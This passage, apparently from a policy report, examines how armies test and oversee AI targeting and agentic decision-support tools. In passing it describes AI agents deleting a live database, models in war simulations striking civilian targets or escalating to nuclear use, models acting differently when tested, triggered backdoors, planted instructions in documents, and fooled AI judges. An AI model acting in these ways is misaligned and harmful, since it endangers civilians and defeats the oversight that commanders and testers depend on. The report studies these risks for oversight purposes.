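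Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), at a US Navy laboratory, propose a similar combination in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*. They pair the AMLAS arguments with a "level of rigor" that reflects how carefully developers did their work. They ask whether weak rigour undermines any of the arguments, and whether the operating environment falls within the distribution of the training data. If it does not, they ask how it differs and whether more data could justify using the model there. These are good questions for a commander's staff to ask, but their slides do not report a trial of the approach on a fielded system.

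### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The assessor's job ends with a finding, such as "the evidence supports the top claim, except for camouflaged launchers". Richard and colleagues leave the decision about whether to use the tool anyway to an authority that is usually outside the test organisation and that also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. A general facing daily missile attacks may reasonably accept a doubt that would be unacceptable in a quiet month. The assessor would have to guess about the campaign to make that judgement, but the finding is only useful to the general if it isn't rewritten to suit the campaign.

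The fielding authority may have to accept risk for the whole campaign, and the commander in the field may have to accept it for a particular operation. It would make sense to let the commander tighten the authority's limits but not loosen them, because only the authority sees the total number of errors.

Few commanders will read an argument with dozens of branches, so the finding should reach them as limits on use. If all five defeaters in the table stood and the unit had gone back to version 3.0, the commander's page might read:

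- Use the list to decide which vehicles to look at next. It does not identify targets.
- Use it only on the southern plain, in clear daylight, with images less than 24 hours old from the two named satellites.
- Do not treat an area as empty because the tool found nothing. Nobody has tested it on camouflaged launchers.
- Brief from the live screen. Copied entries lose their warnings.
- Give each reviewer no more than 12 entries an hour.
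- Stop using the list after seven days unless staff have checked a new sample by drone.

Each limit comes from the top claim or from a defeater, so a commander can trace the reason for it. The page should also name the person who accepted each open doubt.

Limits can cause problems. ASEMS Online tells British officials to ask how a limit will reach the people who need it, how someone will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards and whether several limits might interact badly. In the worked case, one morning's satellite pass could produce all 189 flags at once. At 12 an hour each, four reviewers would need about four hours, and a mobile launcher could be far away by then. The commander would have to add reviewers or start with the flags where a drone is already close. Software can enforce some limits, for example by refusing old images. Others, such as not treating an area as empty, depend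 on discipline, and staff are most likely to forget these under pressure.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they become paperwork written to confirm a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case for Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, which was completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe and the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

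The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), condemned that case as a "lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reprinted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The report concluded that the work became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise, as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

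Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the ministry outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods had any part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were not properly closed or reduced, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. A score based on the share of risks resolved would have been about 60%, and would not have shown that one of the open risks could kill everyone on board.

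Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might be unsafe. Diagrams can make this worse. He has seen some that were yards long, and he warns that Goal Structuring Notation, which AMLAS uses, can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its top goal is the conclusion the team wants to reach.

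An AI targeting tool would be at least as exposed to these pressures. By the time an assessor starts work, an army may have paid for the software, trained thousands of users and announced its success. People could assume the tool is reliable because it has already helped strike thousands of targets, just as they assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The tool's record would be weaker evidence, because mistaken strikes, unlike crashes, may never be discovered. The supplier also has an interest in the assessment's outcome, as the Nimrod's manufacturer did.

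### Can the method be repaired?

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable", but he recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give operators a major role and rename them "risk cases". According to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the British military aviation regulator, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. Haddon-Cave also agreed with two York professors that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. The top claim for the launcher tool follows that advice by setting a tolerable share of wrong entries and stating the conditions under which the claim holds.

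The most common proposal is to have independent people challenge the assurance case. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) favour outside assessors because such assessors have fewer conflicts of interest. The researchers tried their framework on two civilian AI systems and interviewed six experts, with encouraging but early results. They also acknowledge that outsiders may lack access to important data, which would be a serious problem for classified software.

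The Nimrod case shows that assessors need more than independence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". Assessors therefore also need enough time, skill and access to challenge the argument. An army can test them by planting a flaw in a draft case, such as a test report for the wrong software version, and seeing whether they find it.

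Explicit defeaters give assessors specific problems to examine. "Fuel could reach a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression" is hard to dismiss by pointing to 30 years of flying. But recording a defeater helps only if leaving it unresolved has consequences. The Nimrod team also had a list of risks, and officials signed off the case with two-fifths of them unresolved.

The third reply is to give someone the power to refuse. The ministry presumably had that power as the customer, but did not use it. A stronger rule would forbid using the tool for a given purpose while a significant defeater is open, unless a named senior officer accepts the doubt in writing. The rule would still let a general use an imperfect tool in an emergency. But a case could no longer pass just because nobody had read it to the end, and warnings like the ones officers reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike would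 be harder to set aside.

Refusing a useful tool can also do harm, since leaving it unused may leave launchers free to fire. Limiting a tool's use is often better than refusing it outright, and the worked case could still hold against all five of its defeaters if it were narrowed. An army can also track how often its assessors refuse a tool or limit its use. If they have approved 50 tools out of 50 without limits, either the developers are exceptionally good or the assessors are approving tools without proper scrutiny, as the Nimrod's assessors did.

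## Does test evidence stay valid for AI agents that change in use?

Test evidence for an AI agent can go out of date even if no one installs new software, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, its tools and the sources it searches, which can all change in use. An army can still support narrow claims about an agent if it tests complete tasks, monitors the agent in service and sets conditions under which permission to use it expires. Most methods for doing this are new, and researchers have not yet validated them in military command.

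### Agents and the Pentagon's Agent Network

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, keep notes between sessions and delegate tasks to other agents. If an officer asks an agent to track shipping in a strait, it can choose databases, search them, store the results and draft a recommendation. The model usually stays the same. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, know of no widely used language model that keeps learning after release. But the notes accumulate and affect later outputs, so after a month of use an agent may answer the same question differently.

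On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan US intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It builds partly on Palantir's work for Maven. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses relate to military decision-making and predictive targeting, and the longer-term aim is one common network so that units do not each build their own tools.

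The Department of War writes in its official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement contains no error rates, test conditions or retesting dates.

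Oversight of AI agents may be hard to maintain. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge, as many defence offices deploy agents. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, tells the same outlet about a company whose agent wiped a live database. He worries most about a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

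### The assumptions behind existing tests

In August 2026 Richard and colleagues published the most detailed public study of whether existing test methods suit such agents. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and found eight assumptions. Agents weaken all of them:

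| Testers usually assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent combines tools into new sequences of actions |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to search |
| The set of connected tools and databases stays fixed | Units can add tools and further agents after the test |
| Repeated trials sample the same process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
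| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the version stays the same |
| The goal stays the same | The agent may change its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that pass alone will also work together | Agents send each other free text, which the receiver may misinterpret |
| An operator can follow the system and step in | Several agents may act too fast, and too obscurely, for one person |

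The study illustrates the first assumption with an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move to a different support area. The other is protecting the main force an hour before its attack, so moving it would leave that force exposed. A tester who puts both proposals in one category, "reassign a unit", might test only the harmless one.

An agent that chooses its own sources also gives the enemy a new way to manipulate it. A language model can wrongly treat text in a document as an instruction, so an enemy could plant an instruction in a web page or a captured file and wait for an agent to read it. Checking the file's format would not reveal the planted instruction.

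Long tasks make small error rates matter more. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95% of images. If inspecting an object takes 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. An agent that takes 30 independent steps, any of which can spoil the result, has the same problem. For 95% of its runs to succeed, each step must fail less than about 0.17% of the time. Supporting that claim for just one kind of step would take roughly 1,750 trials without a failure.

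Testing whole runs takes much less testing, since 60 runs without a failure directly support a failure rate below 5%. But testers then have to inspect the steps as well as the final answer, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer through an unsafe action. The 60 runs also provide little evidence about longer tasks. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, recommend reporting reliability by task length for this reason. Their design for the Brazilian armed forces is still a concept without a prototype.

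Changes to an agent's memory and tools after testing weaken the argument in an assurance case, because even accurate test results describe the agent with an empty memory and the tools it had at the time.

### Three problems in a command post

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer takes over this picture and whatever the agent has stored. The agent stores observations, such as a radar contact at a certain position, together with inferences from earlier observations, and does not separate the two. Suppose a vessel was 70% likely to be a fishing boat at midnight, and the agent stored it as "fishing boat". If a later inference has an 80% chance of being right when the first is right, the chance that both are right is only 56%, but the morning officer may read both as facts.

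Nobody has changed the software, so the records still show the system that passed the test, and no rule requires a new test. Labelling each entry in the agent's notes as observed or inferred, with its source and time, would help the officer. It would not make the old test evidence valid again, because the agent's behaviour would still depend on notes written after the test.

In another scenario, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans. Neither staff made a mistake. The agent's early steps differed slightly, and later steps built on those differences. An expert can judge each plan by reading it, but judging the planner requires running it many times and measuring how much the plans vary. A commander might reasonably treat an option that appears in nine runs out of ten differently from one that appears in three, but even the more frequent option could still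 be wrong, because all the runs share the model's mistakes.

The hardest of the three cases is an agent that changes priorities across several levels of command. It might move drones from one valley to another because new intelligence justifies the change, or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The output looks the same either way, and lower headquarters may already be acting on it. Testers have no accepted measure for telling adaptation from error. They could start with pairs of test cases, one with new intelligence that should change the priorities and one with the old intelligence reworded. If the agent also moves the drones in the second case, it is reacting to the wording.

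### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims in three groups. The specifiability claims are about whether testers can describe acceptable behaviour in advance, the stability claims are about whether that description stays true, and the composition claims are about whether it holds when agents work together.

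| Group | Claim to support | Candidate method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has a limited role in stated conditions | Sample scenarios from a declared operating envelope, as the self-driving car industry does | War is harder to describe in advance than roads, and has an enemy |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks fine | Check every step, partly with other AI models as judges | The judges make mistakes, and an enemy can manipulate them |
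| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Rules that block forbidden uses of tools | A commander's intent is less precise than a rule |
| Stability | Testers can tell real change from ordinary variation | Repeated runs, then monitoring in service | Good averages can hide instability in some tasks |
| Stability | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and deliberate changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
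| Stability | Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time | Track which conclusions rest on which records | Harm can occur before every copy has changed |
| Composition | The agents meet the standard as a team | Test and red-team the whole team | Tests cover only the scenarios someone tried |
| Composition | Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Distort messages on purpose; use structured handovers | The handover protocols are still emerging |
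| Composition | They can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread | Plant faults at handovers; add independent checks | A false message in the correct form can pass the checks |
| Composition | They can detect behaviour that appears only in the team | Monitor for gradual changes | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Some methods are much more mature than others. Rules that block an action are attractive because testers do not have to predict everything an agent might try. For example, a rule could stop any agent from adding a site to a strike list unless the entry includes an image less than 30 days old, but it could not detect whether the agent had described the image incorrectly.

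AI judges are cheap enough to check thousands of runs, but the evidence that they are reliable is weak. In the first benchmark built from expert-labelled agent runs, no judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use judges to explore and to sort cases for human review, but not to certify an agent.

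Testers need many runs to distinguish a real change in an agent's behaviour from chance variation. Suppose a planning agent recommended a blockade in 60 of 100 test runs and in 45 of 100 runs a month later. If its behaviour had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear only about 4% of the time. With 20 runs in each test, the same rates would give 12 and 9 blockade recommendations, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. A unit that repeats its test only 20 times would therefore miss many real changes or raise many false alarms.

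The case for testing whole teams is stronger. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers combined two language models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3% of the attacks, but together they produced unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The models were not advising a headquarters, so the 43% figure doesn't apply to one, but the experiment shows that a team can be unsafe even when each model is safe alone. Measuring a team is also difficult. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

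The study has important limits. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and public documents tend to leave out what experienced testers do informally. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments, so their claim that the old methods will struggle is an inference from the properties of agents. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints. The researchers also identify human supervision as a problem but do not assess how to assure it, although it is the safeguard the Pentagon stresses most. An army would have to supplement their claims by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

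### Language models in simulated wars

Experiments on crisis decisions give some idea of how much behaviour can shift. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

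| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | one-sixth | 0.90 |

LLaMA and Gemini were statistically distinguishable in the number of strikes, but GPT-4o was too close to both to distinguish from either. The six countries could take at most 252 actions per simulation, so LLaMA chose civilian targets in at least 1.4% of its actions. At that rate, if decisions were independent, a tester who posed 60 single decisions would have a 44% chance of seeing no civilian strike, even though most full simulations included at least one.

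Behaviour also changed during the runs. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target, such as a port or power station, a casualty figure from past conflicts. The average figure for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped after a few turns would have understated the harm. Location also affected some choices. Gemini attacked dual-use targets 1.8 times as often when the same crisis was set in the Middle East as when it was set in the South China Sea.

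Deadlines had a larger effect in a nuclear crisis game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing national leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not.

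GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. On a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to 1,000. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, in one game. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

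A tester who had used only open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious. This is good evidence that an agent's operating envelope should state the time pressure under which it was tested. The size of the deadline effect is less certain, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios whose other features may explain part of the difference, and because a dozen games per model is a small sample.

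Neither experiment gives an error rate for Agent Network or Maven. The models made decisions as national leaders, while a fielded tool advises officers who can reject its output. The models also chose from menus that offered strikes on hospitals or nuclear escalation, and they worked on invented crises without real intelligence. Drinkall says the results do not predict how systems adapted for military use will behave, although he thinks some tendencies could survive retraining. Neither experiment included human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but that study tested older models.

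The experiments show that a model's choices can depend on the length of a run, the deadline and the region. An army should vary all three in its own tests. It may have to build those tests itself, because *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forbids any operational use of its benchmark for military decisions.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but changes when a trigger appears in use. Repeating the original test would not expose either problem, but comparing test runs with records of real use might.

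### Evidence with an expiry date

If evidence can go out of date, permission to use an agent should expire too. Existing rules usually require a new test after a declared change, such as a new software version. For agents, the list of triggers has to be longer. For the naval agent, an army might write conditions like these (the figures are invented):

- Permission ends after 14 days unless the agent passes a new test.
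- It ends at once if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its data sources, or adds another agent.
- It also ends if monitoring shows that the agent's behaviour has moved outside the range seen in testing.
- Until the retest, staff may use the agent's output only to direct sensors.
- A named officer is responsible for each open question, such as how the agent behaves after 60 days of accumulated notes.

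A unit can monitor an agent's behaviour by keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests and regularly giving the copy and the fielded agent the same sample of live cases. Suppose two frozen copies disagree on 10% of cases because of random variation, while the fielded agent disagrees with a frozen copy on 25%. The extra disagreement suggests that memory or other changes have altered the fielded agent's behaviour.

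When the fielded agent disagrees with the copy, it may have become worse, or it may be using useful information that the copy lacks. Someone has to examine the disagreements to find out which. At 200 cases a week, there would be 50 disagreements, which would take 12.5 hours to review at 15 minutes each. The comparison must also keep its original baseline. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, because each week looks much like the last.

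Fielding an agent in stages produces evidence while its mistakes can do little harm. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command uses a version of this approach for agents that work on networks. Human teams check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and let them do more alone as they prove reliable. In October 2026, a human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work. For targeting, an agent could start by working beside the staff with nobody acting on its output, then direct sensors, and only later nominate targets.

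Each step up needs a stated standard, or the agent will advance just because no one has seen it fail. Time in service is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure over ten weeks did the first of them with an almost empty memory, and the 1% bound on the failure rate from 300 clean trials holds only if the system stays the same throughout. Testers can partly fix this by loading an agent with several months of stored notes from an exercise before they test it.

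Some questions will remain open whatever the testers do, so the list of conditions includes a named officer responsible for them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a different role, in which a specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement where AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. The officer responsible for an open question starts work before any engagement. That officer has to arrange the missing test, watch for signs of trouble and withdraw permission if any appear, and so needs the authority to switch the agent off.

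### The case against freezing

The simplest way to keep test evidence valid is to stop the agent from changing, for example by fixing its tools and wiping its memory after every watch. But the agent then cannot hand over a picture of the sea to the next watch, which was the reason for using it. An agent that cannot change is also dangerous if it keeps recommending routes over a destroyed bridge. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that US war plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. They want "living plans" that agents adjust as the battlefield changes. They write for Scale AI, which sells such systems, but outdated plans are a problem regardless of who sells the solution.

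Freezing can also delay repairs. Suppose a known fault causes ten wrong recommendations a week and a full retest takes three weeks. If the unit keeps using the faulty version during the retest, it will receive 30 more wrong recommendations. Installing the repair untested might prevent them, or it might introduce a worse, unknown fault. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues more generally that the military cannot hold back from the technology "because of potential fears" when its enemies may use it.

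These are good arguments against freezing the whole agent, but they do not make evidence from earlier tests valid after it changes. It is more practical to freeze only some parts. Richard and colleagues suggest fixing the parts that control action while memory adapts. This works well for permissions, because a fixed rule can stop an agent from ever sending an order to a launcher. It works less well for recommendations, which are a decision-support agent's main product, because a false entry in memory can spoil them without breaking any rule. An army could therefore keep the agent's observations for the whole campaign but delete its inferences after a day unless an analyst confirms them.

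Repairs need a faster route than a full retest. US medical device regulators and manufacturers can agree in advance on certain kinds of change and the tests each one requires. An army could do the same for routine updates and keep a short set of tests ready for emergencies. A repair to how an agent reads dates would require new tests of everything that depends on dates. Evidence about other functions could remain valid if the developers can show that the repair does not affect them. This is often hard to show for language models, because a small change in instructions can alter behaviour elsewhere. The unit could install the repair before testing is complete, but restrict the agent to directing sensors until then.

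## What do military rules now require of AI decision support?

Few binding rules require anyone to show that a decision-support system is fit for its intended use before a commander relies on it. The main US directive on military autonomy covers weapons, not recommendations. A December 2025 US law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but the deadline is January 2028, and the law does not specify what happens to a system that performs badly. British policy, NATO's principles and a 2023 international declaration cover decision support more directly, but none is legally binding.

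| Instrument | Covers decision support? | Who must test? | Who may refuse? | What must someone record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not explicitly | The Pentagon, for weapons | Senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Nothing about recommendations |
| US section 1533 (2025) | Yes, in "major" systems | The Secretary of Defense | Nobody named so far | How developers built the model |
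| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes | The departments that use the AI | Nobody named | Left to later guidance |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Project teams | More senior people as the risk rises | Ethical risk assessments |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | NATO and its members | Not specified | Sources and methods that others can review |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Each endorsing state | Not specified | Auditable methods, data sources and design |
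| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | Disputed | The state that acquires the weapon | The same state | Not specified |

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

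Both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. They must also have shown suitable performance and reliability in tests under realistic conditions, according to the summary in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon normally has to get it through a demanding review by senior officials, who can refuse it. Outsiders can't tell how often they refuse, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

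The argument that the directive leaves out decision support depends on what it means for an operator to select a target. Suppose Maven lists a building, an officer accepts the entry and a missile flies to the coordinates. Under the directive's definitions, the officer selected the target. The missile's developers need evidence that it flies where the officer sends it, but nobody needs evidence that the building belonged on the list. The missile falls in the less restricted category because a human selected the target, yet selection is the step that the software has changed most. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the gap to a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgment because they don't apply force. A more cautious view, published in Just Security, is that it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

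Even for weapons, the directive does not define "appropriate" judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the setting where a weapon operates. That is true, but someone still has to set the level for each setting.

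In 2026 a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the department "maintains" in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is a poor description of the text. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The revision kept the older wording about appropriate judgment. The official may well be right about how US forces operate, but they could abandon that practice more easily than a written rule.

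#### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how he would reduce the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026).

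Critics have proposed two ways to bring decision support under the directive. One, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, would treat the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then presumably need evidence of how it performs under realistic conditions, as a missile does. But senior officials review weapons that change every few years, while the Pentagon wants to adopt new AI models within 30 days of their release. The officials would either delay every update or approve most of them without reading the evidence.

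Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead write separate duties for decision support into the directive. Commands would name an accountable person for each engagement and keep readable logs, and operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. This avoids arguing about whether a ranked list is a weapon. But the reviews could take a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes per review and five stages, 1,000 targets a day would take 1,250 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 156 people. If all five reviews relied on the same old record, they would add very little protection. Requiring one review against fresh evidence from another source would probably take less time and catch more errors.

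### Section 1533

Congress came closer to requiring testing in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and then to assess every major AI system with it.

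The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built a model, and time periods for validation. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. It could do this by asking for stronger evidence for riskier uses, and it could also set a date when that evidence expires.

The schedule is slow compared with the technology:

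- **1 June 2026:** the Secretary sets up the team.
- **1 January 2027:** he names organisations to lead on AI in particular fields.
- **1 June 2027:** the team finishes its framework.
- **1 January 2028:** the department finishes assessing its major systems.
- **31 December 2030:** the team closes, and another office takes over.

The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but the briefings need not be public. There is no public confirmation that he set up the team on time. If the department keeps to the schedule, it will have seven months to apply the finished framework. GAO counted 378 AI uses in the Pentagon in February 2026. If only 50 of them were major systems, the department would have to complete an assessment about every four days. Maven, which was already helping to choose targets in Iran in February 2026, might not be assessed until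 22 months later.

The definition of a major system creates another gap. A major system must have at least 500 users a year and must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with over 100,000 users, should easily meet the first condition. A specialised program that 200 targeting officers use to rank buildings would not, although it could affect far more lives than a payroll assistant with 10,000 users. The second condition mainly concerns the harm from a break-in, but a tool that works as designed can do just as much harm by giving wrong answers.

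The team's membership is also worrying. The chief digital and AI officer leads it, and the law lists representatives of information, acquisition and research offices and of the military commands. It doesn't mention the independent testing office, DOT&E, or specialists in civilian harm, though the Secretary may add them. The officials who will write the test also have to deliver the projects that will be tested. The chief digital and AI officer's office is responsible for spreading AI through the department, and Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the January AI strategy put that office in charge of a set of "pace-setting projects".

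Most importantly, the law doesn't require anyone to withdraw or restrict a system that fails. The team must design a process for approving uses, and that process could give someone the power to refuse approval. That power would probably matter more than any performance standard in the framework, since the Nimrod assessors also had a list of open risks and the aircraft kept flying.

Other parts of the act address related problems. Sections 6602 and 6603 require intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and to set testing standards for common uses according to risk, as Lawfare explains. This could cover tools that shape a target folder before it reaches a military command. Section 1061 gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them, but like the directive, it focuses on weapons.

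### The push for speed

The AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. In a speech that month, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about tools that direct cameras, but making the same tradeoff for tools that confirm targets would mean accepting mistaken strikes, and treating both uses alike does not make the strategy safer.

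Older Pentagon guidance sets a higher standard of care but has little force. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials in the review said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify who oversees responsible AI and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October.

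Trump's June memorandum is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all AI that national security agencies use. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new memorandum revoked certain restrictions. The new memorandum still calls for rigorous testing and requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The reference to conditions is useful, but no AI system performs entirely without failure, and the memorandum doesn't set a tolerable failure rate.

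The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to send standard testing methods to White House officials for review before any publication. Good methods may therefore exist in classified form. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not the people a strike might kill. Under its closing provisions, no one can use the memorandum to enforce a right against the government in court.

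ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September memo on counter-drone systems requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of use, and officials who reject a request to give a signed explanation. The memo sensibly allows approvals to be conditional or expire after a set time, and bars a service from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. But if officials must justify only refusals in writing, they have an incentive to approve, as does a reviewer who must enter reasons only when he rejects a target. Anyone who extends the memo's approach to targeting software should require a signed explanation for approvals too.

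Congress had not settled the authorisation act for fiscal 2027 by October 2026. The Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give it its own authority for operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A House Armed Services subcommittee text would catalogue test facilities nationwide and allow regional test hubs. More places to test would help, but neither provision sets a standard for AI recommendations. The Senate's version could make testing less independent, because the command would test the systems it wants to field.

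### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, not only to weapons, so it covers a tool that ranks targets. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Teams must also consider safety, security and testing throughout a system's life.

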